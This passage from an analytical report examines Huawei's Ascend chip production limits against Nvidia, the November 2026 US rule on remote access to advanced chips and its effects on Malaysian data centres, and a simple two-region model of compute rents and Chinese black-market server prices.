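Defects also restrict the size of a die. If they fall randomly across a wafer, the share of working dies is approximately

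yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, *D* is about 0.26. With the same density of defects, 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres, the size of the dies in the 910C.

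This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, even though they made the chip slower on paper than the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. McGuire also sees the drop in performance as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, the 960 and the 970. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies per package. China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. But a failure in a larger package wastes more working silicon and memory.

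China's chip-packaging industry also depends on foreign machines, many of which are not under export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond chips together, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026. Until Chinese machines work reliably in large numbers, a Dutch export ban could hurt packaging, one of the strongest parts of the Chinese supply chain.

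### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

Nvidia was moving from the B300 to Rubin in the second half of 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told journalists in September that the company would begin supplying 950DT systems at scale at the end of the year or early in 2027 (company summary in LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, 2026).

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
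|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Chips in one high-speed network | Up to 8,192 | 72 | 72 |
| Network speed per chip, each way (terabytes a second) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The Ascend compares better once price is included. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend is therefore more competitive for running models than for training them, if customers can get one.

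Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 chips and a combined peak of about 16 quintillion 4-bit operations a second. About 470 Rubin chips, or six to seven 72-chip racks, would match that peak. Huawei planned to show a smaller system, with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, at an October conference, according to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

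All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links, where it may be delayed. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

Large systems are useful for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text. Engineers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip holds less of the model. The messages between chips are very short, so delay in sending and receiving them matters more than the capacity of each link. Huawei has experience with such systems, having deployed more than 1,000 of the previous generation by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the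 industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

Huawei is also testing a cluster of 256,000 cards for training large models. If the cluster used only 950DTs, it would need about 80 per cent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese developers to train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. Seven clusters of this size would need about 1.8 million chips.

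Chinese systems also need more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of the older 910C chips, draws about 560 kilowatts, while a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's B200s draws about 145. Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

Cheap power offsets part of the cost of the extra energy Huawei's system uses for each operation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. The price fell to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9.1 cents for American industry. At these prices, energy for each operation costs about 1.4 times as much on Huawei's system as on Nvidia's.

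But electricity is a small part of the total cost. Each chip in Huawei's system uses about $700 worth a year at the lower price, while a new accelerator costs around $20,000. The supply of power matters more than its price. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can power inefficient chips, while some American data centres wait years for a grid connection. But extra electricity can't make up for the chips Huawei has been unable to produce.

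### CUDA, CANN and models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018. Both translate a developer's program into instructions for the chip, divide the work among processors and manage their memory. The most demanding users have spent years correcting CUDA, and such work can make a great difference. In one test, changing only the program that ran the model increased output almost fivefold on an identical Nvidia rack.

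CANN's weaknesses have already delayed a major model. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. The 910C's peak speed is about 80 per cent of an H100's, but McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers had found it performed about 60 per cent as well.

Huawei is trying to catch up by opening its software to outsiders. In February 2026, it announced that it had published all of CANN's components and that they supported common AI programming tools such as PyTorch. It also changed the 950's design to support CUDA's style of programming, which should make existing code easier to adapt. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to help, because they are short of compute and their government guarantees demand for Chinese chips. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind.

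Companies have nevertheless trained some large models entirely on Ascend chips. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascends, using 13.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of words). The training took about 10^25 operations, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is a tenth of the threshold in China's October 2026 draft. The next month Huawei described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascends. In January 2026, Z.ai said it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware.

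These models show that Ascend clusters can complete large training runs, but they are weaker evidence that China can train a frontier model alone. Huawei could assign its own engineers to every fault, and an image generator needs far less compute than a leading language model. One teardown of the 910C also found TSMC processors and South Korean memory, so the chips were not wholly Chinese. Xu expects developers to train many models on the 950DT from 2027, and some of those could be the first large models trained on accelerators whose processors and memory were both made in China.

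### What American data centres buy from China

American companies would not lose any essential step in making accelerators if China stopped selling them manufactured goods, but they would have more trouble connecting and powering the chips.

China makes more than half of the world's circuit boards by value. An AI server needs boards with dozens of precisely aligned layers, and the Chinese company Victory Giant is an important supplier of these to Nvidia. Taiwanese and Japanese companies also make them, but new factories take a year or two to build, and customers then have to test the boards.

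Optical modules could be an even more immediate problem. They turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks, and a large cluster needs hundreds of thousands of them. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest suppliers to American data centres. Both have factories in Thailand. These might keep operating if Beijing blocked exports from China, but they would still depend on their Chinese owners.

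China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and almost all lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type generally used in electricity storage systems. Data centres use batteries to keep running during power cuts and to smooth sudden changes in demand. The South Korean company LG Energy Solution began making lithium iron phosphate cells in Michigan in 2025, but replacing Chinese supply would take several years. For backup power alone, operators could go back to heavier lead-acid batteries.

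Large electrical transformers were scarce even with Chinese supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that American buyers were waiting about 128 weeks for one. These buyers import many from South Korea and Mexico, so a Chinese export ban would mostly lengthen waits at other manufacturers. Server assembly would be the easiest to move, since Foxconn, Quanta and their competitors already build AI servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States.

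Together, these losses could delay American data centres by months and make them more expensive. But several countries already make each product, and none of the products requires technology as hard to copy as extreme ultraviolet lithography.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind before it can begin to catch up. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, or 3.2 per cent measured by memory bandwidth. The memory shortage would have eased considerably by then, but Nvidia's chips would have improved faster than Huawei's.

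The forecast assumes that CXMT expands as planned, that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65 per cent, and that memory supply continues to limit production. Epoch AI also considers a scenario for 2030 with a much larger expansion, in which Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

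McGuire reaches a similar conclusion from the two companies' product plans. Even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, they would have about 2 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. McGuire uses this figure to argue for keeping export controls, but Epoch AI's separate calculation from memory supplies supports the figure itself.

Since McGuire wrote, Huawei has split the Ascend 960 into two chips and brought the training version forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch narrows the gap between the companies' best chips for a few months, but it adds little computing power if there is no memory for the new chips.

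More optimistic forecasts for China depend on foundries and packaging. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC could double its capacity while Huawei combined smaller dies in advanced packages. This could give China large volumes of chips at reasonable yields without the most advanced manufacturing processes. But SMIC already has the capacity to make far more Ascend chips than China can supply with HBM, so doubling that capacity would do little until memory production catches up.

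Huawei's long-term hope is LogicFolding, a method of stacking processor dies. Huawei aims to use it to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 with older transistors. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

Stacking large dies is also much harder than stacking small ones. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of phone processors work, half of the stacks made from two of them will work. With the same density of defects, only about 1 per cent of two-die stacks would work if each die measured 800 square millimetres. Makers can test dies before stacking them, but they still have to throw away the faulty ones.

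Xu predicts that China will become fully self-sufficient in chips "sooner or later". This prediction is compatible with the pessimistic forecasts, because China can stop importing accelerators long before it produces as much compute as the United States. It could probably meet much of its demand for running models by about 2030 if HBM production grows as planned. Matching American output would take longer and probably require better lithography machines or much looser export controls.

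## Access to compute outside the United States and China

Most countries make neither advanced accelerators nor leading AI models, so their companies must get compute from foreign, mostly American, suppliers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. American restrictions therefore matter far more to these countries than Chinese restrictions do. The remote access rule of November 2026 mainly affects data centres that serve Chinese companies, but also makes it harder for companies in five countries to buy chips for themselves.

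### Buying, renting and calling a model

A bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants AI to summarise loan applications could buy a few servers and run a model itself, but it would have to pay for the chips in advance and find engineers to operate them. It could also rent chips from a cloud provider by the hour or the year and install a model of its choice. The simplest option is to call a developer's model through an API and pay by the amount of text processed, though the developer can change or withdraw the model.

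| Route | American limits | Chinese limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Licences for some countries, and for Chinese-owned buyers everywhere | None on finished accelerators; licences proposed for the technology of large clusters |
| Renting chips | Licences for data centres with large Chinese-owned customers | None on foreign customers |
| Calling a model by API | None since Washington withdrew its June 2026 requirement for two Anthropic models | None proposed for most models |
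| Downloading an open-weight model | None on published models | None on published models |

The Malaysian bank can still rent American chips and use American or Chinese models, but it now needs an American licence to buy advanced chips.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy a single H200 but could rent thousands without one. The licence requirement for purchases dates from November 2023. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May that it applies to Chinese-owned subsidiaries wherever they operate. Rentals needed no licence because the bureau had decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in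 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Operators from other countries could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers. A data-centre executive in Singapore, quoted by TechSpot, called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese companies that wanted the best hardware.

The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a Chinese customer. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The same limits apply to customers from other countries under an American arms embargo.

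ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. A company with some Chinese shareholders but a parent in Singapore does not meet the rule's definition, although data centres must investigate Chinese ownership and control when they check their customers. A start-up that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did, might escape the rule, which gives Chinese founders a new reason to leave while Beijing is trying to keep them.

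According to Morrison Foerster, a significant volume is more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. The table converts the threshold into a number of chips, using each chip's peak speed without sparsity.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
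|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

A cluster of 758 H200s fits in 95 ordinary servers. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier 10,000-chip example, such a cluster would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. The threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model, and it will also cover many clusters that only run models. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent freely will shrink with each new generation.

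A Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit from many unconnected operators. That might work for inference, since separate clusters can answer separate users' questions, but it would work poorly for training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The threshold and the method of adding up compute may still change, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise both with the bureau before comments close on 19 January 2027.

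The licence requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. If a Thai operator buys B300s for local customers and later rents 300 of them to Alibaba, it needs a licence at that point, even though the original export was legal. It also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment with little American content. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk being unable to buy restricted American technology in future. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

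The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in an online shop. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But the same accelerators can be used for video recommendations and for training a language model on the same day, so an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its customer runs.

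The new control also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the bureau regulates exports, and selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Closing this route would probably require new legislation. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access.

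The bureau requires a separate licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. American-owned companies are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The rule also keeps or restores licence requirements for countries in several other groups, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

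The bureau can add more countries, and it has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments a reason to police the rental of chips to Chinese companies, even if their own laws don't prohibit it.

### How much Chinese compute is at stake

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast how much compute Chinese companies would have by the end of 2027. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report on the study, gives a total of 8.8 million H100-equivalents, up from 4.6 million. Remote access to foreign clouds would provide 2.8 million of these (32 per cent), up from 1 million in 2026, and would account for 43 per cent of the growth.

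The rule threatens only part of this capacity. The forecast covers remote access in general, so it presumably includes rentals below the threshold, recommendation systems and perhaps data centres in the United States. It also came out before the rule. If Chinese companies lost all 2.8 million H100-equivalents and replaced none, their computing capacity would grow much more slowly, but they would still have 6 million, about 30 per cent more than in 2026.

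Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress's figure for 2026 is near the bottom of that range and may be too low. SemiAnalysis has identified ByteDance as the largest customer of Oracle, the American cloud company. Forecasters expected the two companies' biggest joint cluster, in South-East Asia, to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s by the summer. Measured by TPP, that cluster alone would equal about 850,000 H100s, more than a thousand times the new threshold.

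Before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might have had good reasons not to restrict rentals. Rentals let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers and could be cut off later if necessary. Washington has now used that leverage. Whether it keeps the other two benefits depends on how many licences it grants, since the operator of a licensed data centre would have to tell the government about its Chinese customers and could keep charging them.

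### The American offer

The US government restricts AI sales to Chinese customers but is trying to increase sales to everyone else. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on rivals' systems. Under the order, groups of companies can propose complete packages for export, each of which must include chips, servers and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for a purpose such as health care or farming.

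Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who would own and run the data centres, and says what federal help it needs. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the winners get priority for government loans, guarantees and technical assistance. This could help a country that wants a working system but lacks the money or engineers to assemble one. That country would also be less likely to buy Chinese parts later, since one supplier would have fitted the layers together.

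Winning companies still have to obey export controls, including chip licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the two policies as compatible and says Washington remains committed to "the global adoption of American technology". But a Malaysian or Brazilian company would now find it easiest to rent from an American cloud provider, which can bring in chips without a licence. Renting will appeal less to buyers who want to own their data centres.

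The largest American chip sales abroad have depended on negotiations between governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a state-backed technology company in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The GB300 is a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own CPU. Each allocation equals roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements.

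### Chinese chips, clouds and models abroad

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was trying to sell its older Ascend 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any of these sales. Huawei also offered remote access to more powerful systems that would stay in China.

One of the few foreign projects with a published chip count was in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 in a national AI system that would also use a DeepSeek model. Even if all had been 910Cs, they would have provided only about 2,400 H100-equivalents, a fiftieth of what the US government later allowed G42 to buy. The minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private initiative.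 Huawei told reporters that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Six days before the announcement, on 13 May, the US Commerce Department said in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The department soon replaced this statement with a milder warning to companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, and gave certain Ascend chips as examples.

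The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. Chinese designers and foundries use American software and equipment, so the department presumes that these chips are subject to American rules and that someone broke those rules in producing or exporting them. American law forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know about such a violation. By publishing the presumption, the department made it harder for a foreign buyer to claim ignorance. The guidance exempts people who obtain a chip only to test or analyse it.

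The new wording turned a flat prohibition into a warning, but a bank considering a loan for an Ascend data centre would probably see little difference. The guidance does not name the newer Ascend 950, but the same argument would apply because the chip's TPP of about 8,000 is well above the 4,800 limit. A buyer may also face pressure from China, because MOFCOM warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance could be breaking Chinese law.

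Huawei's foreign sales are weak partly because of American pressure. Another reason is that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, where demand for compute is growing exponentially, according to McGuire. It might still export a few thousand chips to gain a foothold abroad, particularly if Beijing subsidised them, but it cannot replace Nvidia as a supplier to the rest of the world.

Chinese cloud companies have a stronger position abroad. They offer databases, storage and websites as well as AI, and most of that work does not need an advanced accelerator. Alibaba Cloud opened its third data centre in Malaysia in July 2025 and planned a second in the Philippines that October. Its AI services are subject to both American controls. Alibaba needs a licence to buy restricted chips for its foreign data centres, and since November it has been unable to rent large numbers of them from a data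 centre without a licence. An Indonesian company that uses Alibaba Cloud could therefore get less AI compute from it, even though the rule does not treat that company as Chinese.

China's open-weight models have spread furthest because they need neither Chinese chips nor a Chinese cloud. American data centres have helped them spread. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform.

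### Malaysia

Malaysia probably has more at stake in the rule than any other country outside China. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, giant data centres from Johor, next to Singapore, to Senawang, farther north, have become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's data-centre capacity in mid-2025 at about 580 megawatts, or nearly ten times that including planned projects. The 580 megawatts could run roughly 290,000 accelerators at around 2 kilowatts each, the power use per chip of Nvidia's B200 racks, but much of it serves ordinary cloud computing.

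Suppose a Malaysian company owns 10,000 B300s in Johor and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. Their combined TPP is 540 million, 45 times the threshold, so the company must get a licence by 17 February to keep renting them all out. If the US government refuses, the company can continue renting only 222 chips, about 2 per cent, to the developer, unless the developer uses them for recommendations.

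The company then needs new customers for the other 9,778 chips. Malaysian banks and universities are unlikely to want so many at once. It could sell the chips, but transferring them within Malaysia now requires a licence too, unless the buyer is American. So American cloud companies are the easiest legal buyers, and they can bargain hard with an owner who has loans to repay.

If Oracle were the operator instead, it could bring new chips into Malaysia without a destination licence. It would still need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer, because the exemption for American companies does not cover that requirement.

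Suppliers and lenders reacted long before the February deadline. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers about the risk of lawsuits over serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia and the three other South-East Asian countries in the rule. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks paused loans, and some operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips.

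*US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s coming up for sale. One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. If displaced chips end up with dealers like him, the rule against remote access will have increased smuggling. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This evidence covers less than three weeks, and the US government could still approve many of the rentals.

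Part of the reaction may come from uncertainty about past arrangements. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier data centres with Chinese customers were legal. Operators had relied on the bureau's own opinion that renting was not an export. If the government now argues that some of those arrangements broke the law anyway, a licence for future business will not fully protect the operators.

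Chinese restrictions would have a much smaller effect in Malaysia. The licences for cluster technology in the October 2026 draft would affect only buyers of systems with at least 10,000 accelerators, more than three times the number in the Ascend project announced in 2025. Companies that use published Chinese models would not be affected.

A Chinese developer serving customers from Johor could have more trouble. The draft's automatic licence for deploying a large unpublished model abroad covers the developer's own cloud, but it is less clear whether it covers servers rented from Oracle or a Malaysian operator. If it does not, the developer might need American permission for the chips and Chinese permission for the model. Either government could then stop the service to Malaysian users.

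### Whether countries have to choose

The United States has pushed some countries to choose between American and Chinese hardware. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and it later received its large Nvidia allocation. Malaysia's government distanced itself from 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips when keeping them would have meant trouble over a much larger supply of American chips. Because so few Ascends are on offer, a country gives up little by choosing Nvidia and can accept the American demand fairly easily.

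Companies that have given up Chinese hardware can still use Chinese models. G42, which had given up Huawei's hardware, worked with a university in Abu Dhabi to build K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They released it in September 2025 and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. AI Singapore, a national research programme, also switched from a Meta model to Qwen for a version of its model for South-East Asian languages. Neither project required breaking an agreement or an export rule to use Qwen.

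Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all have data centres in Malaysia, so a company there can host its website with one provider and run its AI with another. The November rule makes this harder only where a Chinese cloud provider needs large numbers of American accelerators.

Countries therefore do not have to pick one complete system for now, though some American officials would like them to. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* doubts that governments will readily give up sovereignty for technology that Washington controls. The sudden halt in shipments to South-East Asia supports that doubt, because it also affected buyers with no Chinese customers.

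Washington could force countries to choose between American chips and Chinese models by making chip licences conditional on not running those models. The condition would be hard to enforce, because developers have no record of who runs a downloaded model and data centre operators often cannot see what their customers run. Beijing could force a similar choice by withholding future models from countries that enforce American rules, but companies in those countries could still use the models already published or switch to American ones. For most countries, the practical danger is suddenly losing access to American chips, and running Chinese models on those chips does not protect against that.

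## Effects on the price of compute and AI services

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States and around $3 million on China's black market. Rental prices have diverged much less, because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad until the remote access rule of November 2026. Compute also became much more expensive outside China in 2026. The AI boom caused that increase, and restrictions on Chinese customers probably made it slightly smaller.

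### A model of two regions

Suppose, as the rent for chips rises, China and the rest of the world each demand less compute and supply more. In the table, *p* is the rent for one chip in dollars per hour, and quantities are in arbitrary units.

| | Demand | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 120 − 10*p* | 20*p* |
| China | 60 − 5*p* | *p* |

The numbers are illustrative. Buyers in both regions stop renting compute at the same price, $12, but Chinese supply grows slowly because China's chipmakers lack memory and chipmaking equipment.

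In a single world market, total demand equals total supply:

180 − 15*p* = 21*p*, so *p* = 5

At $5, China uses 35 units but supplies only 5, and gets the other 30 from abroad. If the markets separate completely, supply and demand must balance within each region:

Rest of the world: 120 − 10*p* = 20*p*, so *p* = 4

China: 60 − 5*p* = *p*, so *p* = 10

The rent doubles in China, where use falls from 35 units to 10. It drops by a fifth elsewhere, because suppliers have lost their Chinese customers. The result is the same whether the US blocks sales or China blocks purchases, so it is impossible to tell from a price gap alone which government caused it.

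Rents are more extreme in the first months, because data centres take time to build or scrap. The rest of the world still has 100 units, and the rent there must fall to $2 before its own customers will use them all. China has 5 units, and the rent there jumps to $11. Suppliers outside China then build less and Chinese suppliers build more, which moves the rent to $4 outside China and $10 inside it.

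Both regions need memory. If scarce memory adds $1.50 an hour to the cost of supplying a chip, the rent rises from $4 to $5 outside China and from $10 to $10.25 inside. The rent outside China is then back to its level before the split, so anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that the split had no effect.

In practice, the two markets are also not completely separate. If smugglers can move compute into China at a cost of $3 an hour, the gap between the two rents cannot exceed $3, and rents settle at $7.50 in China and $4.50 elsewhere. A stricter crackdown raises the cost of smuggling and widens the gap.

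| Situation | Rent outside China | Rent in China |
|---|---|---|
| One world market | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Just after a complete split | $2.00 | $11.00 |
| After supply has adjusted | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| The same, with scarce memory | $5.00 | $10.25 |
| A split with smuggling | $4.50 | $7.50 |

Economists measure buyers' gains by the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. By that measure, once supply has adjusted to a complete split, buyers outside China gain 75 and suppliers there lose 90, a net loss of 15. In China, suppliers gain 37.5 and buyers lose 112.5, a net loss of 75.

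### Costs that the model leaves out

Chip companies have large fixed costs. If a generation of accelerators costs $5 billion to develop, the development cost is about $850 for each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, but $3,300 for each of Huawei's 1.5 million. If Nvidia lost a fifth of its sales, its development cost per chip would rise by only about $210. Smaller companies in a separate Chinese market would have much higher development costs per chip.

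Building a second set of factories also adds costs. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. That factory uses TSMC's own methods and the same foreign machines, both of which a Chinese copy of the whole supply chain would have to replace.

Separation also weakens competition. Huawei already dominates Chinese production, and without Nvidia it could charge more unless Beijing objected. Outside China, Nvidia would no longer face the threat of cheap Chinese accelerators, though that threat is still small.

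Delays make prices swing further than the model predicts, because companies order new factories based on current prices and may finish them years later in a very different market.

### The premium on restricted chips

The table shows the prices sellers in China have asked for an eight-chip Nvidia server. The first row, from Digitimes, is for the slightly older B200. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives the 2026 figures up to October and the American price of $550,000. The two November figures come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

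| Date | Asking price in China | Multiple of the price abroad |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000–490,000 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | $0.8–1 million | 1.4–1.8 |
| September 2026 | Over $2.2 million | 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5 |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6 |

Most of the increase since April came before the remote access rule of 16 November. In early December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report of a $3 million black-market price for Nvidia servers. Between a tenth and a quarter of the increase came after the rule, depending on which of the later figures is more typical.

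Industry sources quoted in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* blamed the earlier price increase on strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. In March, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to The Next Web (2026), the arrest frightened brokers and shipping companies and sharply reduced supply.

*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the June price rises to a Chinese customs freeze as well as American enforcement. Servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, also rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

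These are asking prices, and few servers may actually sell at them. Caijing followed a trader who flew to Shenzhen to find B300s and waited one evening outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying. The 40 or 50 other people there were all middlemen too. After two months the trader had not completed a deal. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen say that B300 servers have sold out and that buyers have to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s.

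The prices of different chips are at least consistent with one another after adjusting for performance. The next table divides each price by the chip's total processing performance (TPP), measured in H100-equivalents. It uses the $3 million black-market price, the H200 price that Reuters reported for the end of October, and Epoch AI's assumed price for Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
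|---|---|---|
| B300, United States | $69,000 | $20,000 |
| B300, Chinese black market | $375,000 | $110,000 |
| H200, Chinese unofficial market | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, without server | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The Nvidia prices include a share of the server, but the Ascend price does not. If the rest of the server doubled the Ascend's cost, a Chinese company would pay two to four times as much to use Huawei's chips as an American company pays for the same amount of computing on Nvidia's. This ratio is the most useful measure of what separation costs China, since black-market chips are a small part of its supply.

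Some buyers pay $110,000 for performance that Huawei sells for $40,000 to $80,000, probably because they need Nvidia's software or faster memory. Huawei may also be rationing its chips and charging less than customers would pay, in which case its prices understate the shortage.

### Rents inside and outside China

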